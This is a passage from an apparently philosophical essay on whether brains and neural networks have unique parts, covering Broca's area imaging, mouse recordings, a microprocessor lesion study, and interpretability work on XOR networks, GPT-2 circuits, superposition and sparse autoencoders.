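Something like this may have happened with Broca's area. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, scanned 40 people while they read sentences and lists of nonwords, and analysed each person separately. Within the usual borders of Broca's area, they selected one group of voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures) that responded more to sentences, and another that responded more to nonwords, which were harder to remember. Some of the people also did six other tasks, each in an easier and a harder version.

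The table shows how much more active each group was during the harder version of four of these tasks, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal.

| Task | Sentence voxels, front | Sentence voxels, rear | Nonword voxels, front | Nonword voxels, rear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Spatial memory | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Verbal memory | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
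| Stroop test | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

In the front half of Broca's area, the voxels that preferred sentences hardly responded to difficulty. In the rear half, they responded to it in the verbal memory task and the Stroop test, which both involve verbal material. The voxels that preferred nonwords responded to difficulty in nearly every task. At least 90 per cent of the participants had both kinds of tissue, side by side.

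The selection method made some of this contrast likely. Because the nonwords were harder, choosing voxels that responded more to sentences tended to exclude voxels that respond to difficulty. Tissue that responded strongly to both language and difficulty could have ended up in neither group. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Broca's area contains two kinds of tissue, but not that all of its tissue is one or the other.

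In *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind*, Fedorenko and Blank (2020) argue that the traditional area contains parts of two natural kinds, or groupings that reflect real divisions in nature. One subregion belongs to a network that specializes in language, and the other belongs to the multiple-demand network, which is active in many kinds of difficult task.

Averaging across people can hide this border because its position varies. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people have language tissue at some point on a standard brain map, and the other 40 have multiple-demand tissue there. The group average at that point will respond to both sentences and sums, even if nobody's tissue responds to both. Most of the experiments in Anderson's collection probably reported such averages, and he assigned activations to regions whose centres were up to 13 millimetres away. Some of the reuse he found may therefore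 come from drawing borders in the wrong places.

The choice of task can have a similar effect. In *Language-related domain-specific and domain-general systems in the human brain*, Campbell and Tyler (2018) argue that general-purpose regions appear in language studies mainly because researchers ask people to make judgements about what they hear. When people just listened, processing grammar activated only a left-sided language system and the auditory network.

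But reuse remains even with better borders. The multiple-demand tissue inside Broca's area responds to arithmetic, spatial memory and the Stroop test, even when researchers locate it separately in each person. Someone who thinks each region has a single job could say this tissue does one thing, such as controlling attention when a task is hard. That may be right, but it requires the kind of renaming that Price and Friston recommended.

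### Finding the network without using language

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, reject the idea of a separate language network. They call the method for finding it circular, because researchers use responses to language to define the network and then test whether the same tissue is selective for language. They also think the network appears only when researchers average over many kinds of linguistic processing, and that particular kinds, such as processing different grammatical forms, involve the whole brain. They doubt that the network would still understand text if someone cut it out and kept it in a vat.

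The vat objection is weak. A heart on a laboratory bench doesn't circulate blood, but its function in the body is still to pump it. The circularity objection is only partly right. Selecting tissue that responds to sentences doesn't guarantee that it won't respond to music, so the lack of response to music is still informative. The averaging objection is more serious, because the map could omit tissue that contributes a little to many linguistic tasks.

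Researchers can answer the charge of circularity more fully by finding the network without using language. In *A language network in the individualized functional connectomes* (2026), Cory Shain and his colleagues looked for it in 1,199 people by grouping brain locations whose activity rose and fell together. According to Stanford (2026), the network appeared even when people were resting, doing a puzzle or listening to music. Like other maps of brain communities, these groupings depend on the analyst's settings, but here the settings produced a network that language tasks had already identified.

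*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* describes another experiment that helps with the worry about difficulty. In it, 52 people read sentences and nonwords under six conditions, one of which was reading with no task. Comparing sentences with nonwords picked out the same voxels in every condition.

The number of parts may differ between people. According to *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, a 2026 study of the prefrontal cortex, four out of ten people had an extra language patch in territory that group maps assign to another network. The patch responded to language but not to a spatial memory task, and the tissue next to it did the opposite. This makes it hard to give a single count of specialists for the human brain, but someone who holds the single-carving view can reply that each brain has its own correct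 count.

### Recordings from the whole mouse brain

A scanner voxel contains very many neurons, so tissue that looks unspecialized in a scan might still contain specialized cells. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience laboratories, has recorded single neurons across most of the mouse brain. Mice earned water by turning a wheel to move a pattern from the left or right of a screen to the centre. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, report recordings from 621,733 neurons in 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas.

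The spread of activity depended on what the researchers looked for. After controlling for the mouse's choice and other variables, they found that only 0.5 per cent of neurons distinguished left from right in the first tenth of a second after the pattern appeared. More regions carried information about the choice, and activity related to movement and reward appeared almost everywhere. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, likewise decoded the movements of licking mice from more than 20 regions.

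The spread also depended on time. The main visual areas began to distinguish the two sides within about 35 to 80 milliseconds of the pattern appearing, while several regions in the midbrain and hindbrain took 100 to 120 milliseconds. A map of the regions that carry the visual signal would therefore show fewer regions at 50 milliseconds than at 120.

These recordings make it hard to believe that each kind of information stays in its own module. They are weaker evidence about what each region does. Meshulam and colleagues note that in earlier studies, silencing a region that seemed to be involved in decisions sometimes had little effect on behaviour. That region may have received the information without using it, or other regions may have been able to do its job. The recordings also don't test whether the 279 areas are the right parts, because the researchers took the borders from a standard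 atlas.

### Which parts can change separately?

The philosopher John Zerilli, in *The Adaptable Mind* (2020), argues that the mark of a module is separate modifiability, meaning that we can alter or remove it without changing how the other parts work. He accepts the evidence that brain regions are reused for different functions, so he doubts that anything as large as a language system is a module. If the system shares components with memory and action, damage to it will affect memory and action too. He thinks perhaps only something like a cortical column could be a module. A column is a group of neurons, usually less than a millimetre across, that runs through the thickness of the cortex.

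People with aphasia are the obvious counterexample. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev cite patients who have lost much of their language but can still do mathematics, perceive music and work out what other people are thinking. Zerilli explains this by suggesting that the brain may contain several copies of the same basic circuit. An injury could then destroy the copy used for language and spare the one used for arithmetic, although both perform the same operation. This is possible, but it conflicts with the claim that only very small parts can be modules. The copy used for language would be separately modifiable and could be much larger than a column, even though it wouldn't have an operation of its own.

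Columns may not be the right level at which to stop dividing the cortex. In 2005, the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of research and found no function that columns in general perform. Some squirrel monkeys, for example, have clear columns for signals from the left and right eyes, while others have almost none and seem to see just as well.

A part with a distinct job can also be smaller than a cell. Anderson's *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* describes starburst amacrine cells, which help the eye detect motion. Each branch responds to things moving outwards along it from the cell body, independently of the others. But this response depends partly on inhibition from neighbouring cells, so changing one cell can alter how its neighbours work. The branch is a module in the sense that it does a distinct job, but it fails Zerilli's test.

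Like Simon's criterion, the test needs a threshold, because someone has to decide how much the other parts can change and still count as working as before.

### One language specialist or five?

Good evidence now supports a boundary between the language network and its neighbours. Researchers have found it by using language tasks, by measuring correlations in brain activity at rest, and by studying patients who lost language but kept other abilities. The first two methods rely on fMRI and the third doesn't, so the agreement among all three comes close to what Wimsatt means by robustness. The boundary's exact location is less certain. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev accept that neighbouring areas may merge gradually. They have dropped an area in the angular gyrus from the network because it also responds strongly to meaningful things other than language. *The Extended Language Network* describes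 17 further areas that respond to language but whose role is still unclear.

It is harder to settle how many specialists the network contains. Its core has five areas in the left hemisphere. All five respond to both word meanings and sentence structure, and they respond most strongly to the same sentences. We could count five specialists by location or one by what the areas respond to. Global workspace theory would support counting five if the areas could compete with one another for the workspace, but fMRI is too slow to show whether they do.

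The network's function is the least settled question. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev call "language" a convenient shorthand, because the network doesn't seem to track how sentences fit together into a story. It also doesn't have the separate areas for grammar and meaning that a list of functions taken from linguistics might suggest.

The view that the number of modules depends on what we want to explain works well here. We can treat the whole language network as one module to explain why someone with aphasia can still do arithmetic. But damage to the rear temporal area tends to cause more severe and longer-lasting problems than damage to the network's other areas, and we have to count that area separately to explain the difference.

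## A microprocessor and a small XOR network whose workings are fully known

Some of the disagreement about the language network may come from missing data. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, and researchers can't silence its parts one at a time. If missing data explained all of the disagreement, people who knew a system's full causal structure would agree about its parts. Researchers have tested this on a computer chip and on an artificial network with nine units.

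### Breaking a chip one transistor at a time

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They counted 3,510 transistors, which are switches that turn one another on and off. Other people had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its parts connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it in full. They studied three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviour.

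In one experiment, they imitated brain damage by forcing each transistor in turn to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

A neurologist might conclude that some of the 186 transistors were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any game can use. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong subtracts before drawing its first picture. Damage to the subtraction circuit would stop Donkey Kong and spare the other two, but it would also stop a fourth game that subtracts this early. The label "Donkey Kong transistor", which fits the first three games, would then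 fail on the fourth, much as Putnam's grouping of the rock's states failed in the fifth minute.

The damaged transistor does affect Donkey Kong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of causal relevance from a causal role, which is the operation a part performs. To test a claim about a role, researchers must predict what else will change and what will stay the same when they interfere with the part.

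Jonas and Kording think their experiment would have worked better if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The games were a poor choice of behaviors to explain because they share so much of the same circuitry. The experiment also covered only the start of each game, and a transistor that is stuck on isn't the same as a missing one. Some of the 1,565 apparently harmless transistors may therefore matter later in a game, or only when stuck off.

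Other methods found real structure but not the chip's overall organization. In one region, a program sorted the transistors by their connections and found several types, including one that holds a value between ticks of the chip's clock, although the transistors are all physically of one kind. Five transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, but none of them directly helped set it. Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity within several areas and looked for influences between them. They correctly found that the registers, which are small stores for numbers, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. They didn't have to find the chip's parts to use this method, because they had placed each recording inside a circuit whose function they already knew.

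Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had made a similar point with an imaginary case. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and discovers that the video card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

The usual objection is that brains aren't processors. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a blog post, questions the premise that the brain works like a supercomputer. Jonas and Kording accept that brains and processors are very different, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to do better on the brain, which is more complicated. *Neuroscience needs behavior* (2017) raises a more interesting doubt about whether we should expect to learn about processes by examining the processor. The barrels in Donkey Kong are part of the game's program, which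 is stored on a cartridge outside the processor. To explain why a barrel rolls down a ramp, we need the parts of the program, which we won't find however we divide up the transistors.

### Is the block diagram the right division?

Jonas and Kording could judge these methods failures because they already had an engineer's diagram to compare the results with. The diagram has separate blocks for fetching instructions, decoding them, storing numbers and doing arithmetic. The arithmetic block contains an adder, which consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Benster explains in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that Jonas and Kording think this hierarchy would satisfy an electrical engineer. This leaves open whether the diagram describes the chip or only how engineers like to think about it.

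There is good evidence that the block diagram describes the chip. The blocks occupy definite areas of the silicon, and engineers can state exactly how each block's outputs depend on its inputs. An engineer could replace the adder with a different circuit that also adds, and the other blocks would work as before. The diagram also applies to every program the chip can run, including those written after the chip was new. Someone who found the chip without any documents could in principle discover all this, so the case for the blocks doesn't rest on what the designers intended.

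But the same evidence supports other divisions. The chip works with numbers of eight binary digits, so we could instead divide the registers and the adder into eight slices, one for each digit. Suppose the wire that carries the digit worth 8 gets stuck at 1. Any number that should have a 0 in that place will then arrive 8 too large, whichever register it came from. The slices explain this fault better than the blocks do, though the blocks better explain why a broken adder gives wrong sums but leaves the stored numbers intact.

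These two divisions conflict, because each slice contains pieces of several blocks. Both follow from the wiring, and a random grouping of transistors would explain neither fault. Complete knowledge of the chip therefore supports the plural-carvings view better than the single-carving or conventional views. The block diagram is special only because it explains how a processor can run any program, which is what people most often ask about processors.

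The chip has modules, but the experiment's methods mostly missed them, so we shouldn't conclude that a brain lacks modules just because the same methods find none.

### Every explanation of a network with nine units

Unlike the chip, a trained network has internal workings that nobody designed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. The network has two inputs, two layers of three units and one output. They wanted to know whether only one explanation of such a network would pass the tests researchers use, and this network was small enough for them to list every candidate.

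An explanation has to state what algorithm the network runs and where in the network each step happens. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for finding such an explanation.

Researchers who use the "where-then-what" strategy first look for a circuit by deleting some of the network's units and links and running what remains by itself. If what remains still gets every answer right, it is a perfect circuit. The researchers then interpret each unit in it as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The interpretation must be consistent, which means that translating a unit's incoming activity into 0s and 1s and then applying the gate must give the same result as letting the unit respond and then translating its activity.

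The "what-then-where" strategy starts from an algorithm, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both are". Researchers look for units that hold the algorithm's intermediate results and test each candidate with interchange interventions. The score is the percentage of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output, so a perfect mapping scores 100 per cent.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in this one network. Each had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. With the other strategy, they tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each.

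As the networks' two middle layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The true totals are higher because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation.

By contrast, when the researchers trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell between one gate and four, then showed no clear change up to six. They had expected a fall because more tasks leave a network with less spare capacity. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

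These results are awkward for the explanandum-relative view. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour and the kind of explanation, so the rival explanations don't just answer different questions or use different grains. Thousands of incompatible explanations passed their tests, even though the explanandum was exact (XOR has only four possible inputs) and every fact about the network was known.

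A defender can reply that some of the tests were too weak, and the paper's appendix contains an example. One circuit in another XOR network had 24 consistent interpretations, two of which agree about every unit except the output. Two units, P and Q, feed the output. On one interpretation the output computes "not P", and on the other it computes "Q and not P". These gates differ only when P and Q are both 0, which none of the four inputs produces.

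A single intervention could decide between the two interpretations. When both inputs are 1, P is 1 and Q is 0. If we overwrite P with the activity it has when only one input is 1, both units are 0. The first interpretation then predicts an output of 1, and the second predicts 0. Both interpretations passed the consistency test because it covers only what the network does on its normal inputs, which is the same gap as in Putnam's proof.

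Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. A pragmatic one is to accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network, without requiring it to be unique. That may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't help a global workspace theorist, because two explanations that predict the same outputs could contain different numbers of parts.

Another response is to make the criteria stricter. One option is to choose the circuit with the fewest parts, but Méloux and colleagues see no good reason to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more unit. A better criterion would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. They also recommend checking explanations against several kinds of evidence, which is close to Wimsatt's test of robustness. But they allow that a unique explanation may not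 be possible. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different things but predict the same results.

### Spare parts and loose tests

A large number of explanations can mean that the system contains spare parts, or that the tests are too easy to pass. In the four-unit example, suppose that only A carries the lamp's signal to the read-out, and that the other units don't interfere. Any group that includes A will then pass as a circuit when we delete the rest. There are eight such groups, and seven of them pass only because the test allows idle units.

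Now suppose that A and B can each carry the signal. The number of circuits rises to 12, and two of them, A alone and B alone, do not overlap. This redundancy is a fact about the network, so no stricter test will remove it.

Researchers can look for redundancy by silencing parts separately and then together. Hu and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Li and colleagues in which mice had to prepare a movement and wait. When the researchers briefly silenced a planning area in one hemisphere, the activity there soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, it didn't recover before the wait ended. Either side could apparently keep the plan and restore it to the other.

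The hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit in the XOR network show that the criteria are loose. Redundancy can't explain them, because the circuit's units, links and activity are the same under every interpretation. The 85 circuits are harder to classify, since some may be separate routes from input to output and others may be one route with idle units attached. The counts fell when networks had more tasks, which fits both possibilities, because spare capacity leaves room for both duplicate routes and idle units.

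### Rival circuits in a language model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that could do the same task in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One task used sentences such as one in which Kristi gives Juana a mango, and the model had to supply Juana's name. They treated the model as roughly 32,500 links between components and searched for small sets of links that could do the task with every other link set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its links.

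This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 links, that both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 links, about 4 per cent of the two circuits' combined links. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can have several distinct mechanisms for the same task, all present during normal operation.

Neither circuit made up for the loss of the other, though the two look redundant. When the researchers deleted all the links of either circuit from the model, more than nine-tenths of the other circuit remained, but accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between two names. Either the 96 shared links are essential, or the rest of the model prevents the surviving links from doing the job.

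There are other signs of a common core. The circuits share twice as many links as two random sets of the same sizes would (about 46), despite the penalty. Among 20 circuits for the same task, 11 links appeared in every one, whereas chance would almost certainly produce none. Those 11 links alone gave the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, and just three of them gave it 86.7 per cent of the time.

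Chen and colleagues deny that even these three links are indispensable. Accuracy stayed above 99 per cent when they deleted any one of them from the full model, but fell to about 31 per cent when they deleted any two. This is their best evidence of redundancy, because they removed the links both separately and together and left the rest of the model unchanged.

They also barred the search from using any of the three. It then found no accurate circuit for the whole task, but it did find some for each of the two sentence patterns in the test. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because within one pattern the right name always comes in the same place. A circuit could succeed by picking, say, the first name in the sentence, which would be an easier task rather than a different way of doing the original one.

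Some of the variety comes from a loose criterion. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the two least similar circuits from repeated searches shared 6 per cent of their links when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34 per cent when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. A stricter requirement removes some of the rival circuits, but not all of them. Some of the remaining variety may come from the search itself, which has so many combinations of links to choose from that it may partly build a circuit that does the task, just as the trained maps of Sutter and colleagues supplied abilities that their models lacked. Running the same search on a network with random weights would help to show how much the search contributes.

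### All the subsets of twelve neurons

Other researchers start from a group of neurons instead of a set of links. The company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz tested different neurons from Goodfire's, in three smaller models, and chose groups of 12 so that he could try all 4,096 subsets of each.

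One of his questions was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", the model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz overwrote 12 neurons with the activity they had when he asked only who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases across the three models, the intermediate answer (here "Simba") then scored higher than the correct answer. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

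The full group was rarely needed to change a model's answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that did so had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons change the answer | Questions where separate subsets each change it |
|---|---|---|
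| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were less common when the model was confident, meaning the right answer started with a large lead in score over the intermediate one. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a small lead but only 4 of the 13 with a large lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off between small and large after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

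Simple addition could explain the alternative groups. Suppose that overwriting any one of four neurons reduces the lead by 1 point. If the lead is 1.5 points, any two of the neurons can change the answer, so the four form two separate pairs that can each change it. If the lead is 3.5 points, it takes all four, even though each neuron contributes the same amount as before. Yavuz found that the effects of his neurons did roughly add up, although the effect of a subset tended to be somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' effects. The number of alternative groups may therefore depend more on the size of the lead than on redundancy in the model.

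Besides, finding two separate ways to change an answer doesn't show that there are two ways to produce it. Two links in a chain aren't redundant, since cutting either one breaks the chain. To show redundancy, Yavuz would have to find subsets that can each preserve the right answer when the other is damaged.

A further experiment shows how ablation can mislead. In a fourth model, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when he gave the same 12 neurons the activity they had on other questions about capitals, the lead hardly changed. Their activity was nearly constant across questions. The model depended on that steady activity, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about particular capitals.

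All these results depend on which 12 neurons Yavuz picked. He chose them mostly for their individual effects, so he could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. He tested at most 11 questions of the *Lion King* type in each model, and intervened only at the last position in the prompt. He identified the separate subsets by their scores, without checking what the model would write.

Some of his measurements were more stable than the groups. When he rephrased a question, the most effective subsets stayed the most effective, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98, but the same neurons did very little when he applied them to a different question. Each neuron's contribution to a particular answer therefore seems to be a fairly steady fact about these models, while which neurons count as "the group that changes the answer" depends on the size of the lead.

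## Neurons, directions and weights as the parts of a language model

Chen and colleagues built their circuits from links between a model's components, and Yavuz built his groups from neurons. Both took their smallest pieces from the model's design. But a model's activity at any moment is a list of numbers that we can describe along many sets of axes, and the neurons are only one such set. A researcher therefore has to choose the pieces before grouping them into modules. The main candidates are single neurons, directions that combine many neurons, and portions of the weights that connect neurons.

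### When rotating the axes changes nothing

Suppose one set of weights produces the activity of two units and the next set of weights reads it, with nothing in between. If we rotate the activity by 45 degrees and adjust the next weights to undo the rotation, the two changes cancel. In symbols, where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of weights and R is any rotation,

W₂W₁x = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x.

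Each unit in the rotated network mixes the two original units, but the rotated network gives the same output as the original for every input. A linear part of a network like this one has no special axes.

Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) anticlockwise by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed the answer. Researchers use the term "privileged basis" for a set of axes that a network's operations single out in this way.

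This helps with a problem in the four-unit example. When the units respond in proportion to their inputs, their sums and differences never influence one another, so by both independence and compression these quantities are better parts than the units. Suppose instead that outside signals can push a unit's activity below zero, and that a unit sends a signal only while its activity is above zero. If all four units are at 0, their total stays at 0. If A is at 1, B is at −1 and the others are at 0, the total also starts at 0, but at the next step it is 1 + 2w, because B no longer cancels A. The next total therefore depends on how the activity is distributed among the units. Chalmers had to require that parts be places, but here the network's behaviour is a reason to prefer the units.

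A privileged basis still leaves some freedom in how we describe the network. We can list the units in any order. With ReLU, we can also double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it without changing the network's output. The raw size of a weight is therefore a poor measure of how much one unit affects another. This is a further problem for methods that look for modules by grouping units with large weights between them.

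### One neuron, several meanings

A privileged axis doesn't have to represent any one thing. The nonlinearity makes it matter which axes the network uses, but it doesn't determine what activity along each axis represents.

Early studies of vision networks disagreed about whether single neurons were special. According to the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues tested whether units matched objects, textures and other concepts that people had labelled in images. When they rotated the axes, fewer of the resulting directions matched a concept. Bau's test was harder to pass by accident because it used a fixed list of labels, whereas people can find a common theme in almost any set of pictures.

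Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one neuron in a vision network that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Google language model that responds to conversational prose and to code for styling web pages.

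One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features' directions overlap. Suppose two units represent three features. We can give the features directions 120 degrees apart and read each one by measuring how far the activity extends along its direction, counting negative values as 0. If only one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which count as 0, so all three readings are correct. If two features are present, each has a reading of only 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues found such arrangements in small trained networks.

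Superposition makes neurons respond to more than one feature, but this can also happen without superposition, as the researcher Neel Nanda notes in a glossary that the post on superposition cites. Suppose the lamp raises the activity of both A and B, while the buzzer raises A and lowers B. Each unit responds to both the lamp and the buzzer, but there are only two features for two units, and the sum and difference of A and B separate the two features perfectly.

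### Special axes and hidden structure

Most language models are transformers. A transformer's layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The layers do this through weights, so we should be able to rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's output. The stream should therefore have no privileged basis, meaning no set of axes that the architecture favors.

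In 2023, Elhage and colleagues nevertheless found that some of its axes had unusually large values. They thought the most likely cause was Adam, a widely used training procedure. Adam sets the size of each adjustment separately for every weight, so it works differently if we store the same weights along rotated axes.

These axes are special in a weaker sense than neurons are. If we rotated the residual stream of a finished model and adjusted the weights to match, the model would give the same answers. The axes that stand out are therefore evidence of how the model got its weights, but they aren't a privileged basis, because the model's behavior doesn't depend on them.

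A network can also have structure without any special axes. Suppose it encodes pairs of letters by writing 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so that CA becomes (3, 1). Changing the second letter from A to B always adds (0, 1), whatever the first letter is. If we rotate these vectors by 45 degrees, CA becomes about (1.41, 2.83), and neither number stands for a letter any more. But changing the second letter from A to B still always adds the same vector, now about (−0.71, 0.71).

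McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, look for structure of this kind. They propose that the parts of a representation are fillers paired with roles, such as "cats" with "subject". Simply adding a vector for each word would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same representation, whereas pairing each word with a role keeps them apart. Their formula is

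W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where f is the vector for a filler, r is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. W and b can rotate, stretch and shift the result.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the activity of several kinds of network, including seven large language models. When they replaced a network's vectors with the formula's, the network's behaviour changed little. They could also edit the pairings to make a model given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behave as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for pairings that were not used in fitting it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. The trained maps of Sutter and colleagues did badly on sentences with new names, so the formula's success on new pairings is better evidence that the structure belongs to the model. But the researchers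 supply the list of roles, and a different list might also fit.

### Features from a second network

Researchers who think features are directions need a way to find them. One popular method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity of the first. It turns the activity x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds x from that list:

f = g(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c.

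E and D are weight matrices, b and c are constants, and g is a nonlinear function that sets most feature strengths to zero. Training makes the rebuilt activity x̂ close to x while keeping few features active at once. Each column of D is the direction of one feature.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) describes how researchers found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons, and later about 34 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. These totals are weak evidence of how many features the models have, because researchers choose how many features an autoencoder can learn. A larger autoencoder often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a feature for dogs might become separate features for dogs in stories and dogs in adverts.

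In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that the features sparse autoencoders find are not canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of parts that can't be broken down further. When they moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, some carried information the smaller ones had missed, so the smaller lists were incomplete. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of another, and many features broke down into more general ones. For instance, a feature for Einstein could break down into features for scientists, Germany and fame.

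The features also depend on the random numbers an autoencoder starts training with, which are generated from a value called a seed. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learned substantially different features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this instability among the method's problems in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

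*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives figures for transcoders, a related method. A transcoder also learns a long list of features, but it predicts a block of neurons' output from its input instead of rebuilding a layer's activity. The table shows how many features had a close match in a second transcoder trained with a different seed, and how many of those also closely matched a single neuron in the model.

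| Size of the transcoder | Features that recur | Recur and match a neuron | Recur but match no neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

About 30 per cent of the features in the smallest transcoder recur, but only about 2 per cent of those in the largest do. Making a transcoder larger therefore mostly adds features that another run wouldn't find. Among features that match a neuron, over 90 per cent recur, in both the smallest and the largest transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only these features correspond reliably to something in the model. This seems too strong, since by their own figures more than half of the recurring features in the largest transcoder match no neuron.

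Even a feature that recurs in every run might not be the only good way to describe the activity. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a successful autoencoder shows only that a sparse description exists, not that it is unique. They add that what researchers can find out depends on how they can interact with a model. For example, we can't distinguish a magnetized iron filing from an ordinary one by looking at or weighing them, but we can with a magnet. This is a good reason to test features by intervening on them, but it doesn't support the explanandum-relative view, because the magnetized filing was already magnetized before anyone tested it.

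### Dividing the weights instead

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide a model's weights instead of its activity. Half of them work at Goodfire, and they developed the method themselves, so the results below are the developers' own. They require a division to meet four criteria:

1. The pieces add up to the model's actual weights.
2. As few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
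3. The output stays the same whichever of the unneeded pieces we remove, in any combination.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth criterion, the whole model could count as a single piece, just as any function meets Salatiello's definition of a modular system, with one module. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit each piece to reading one direction of activity and writing another. They also penalize pieces that matter for many inputs, because such a piece can combine two unrelated jobs.

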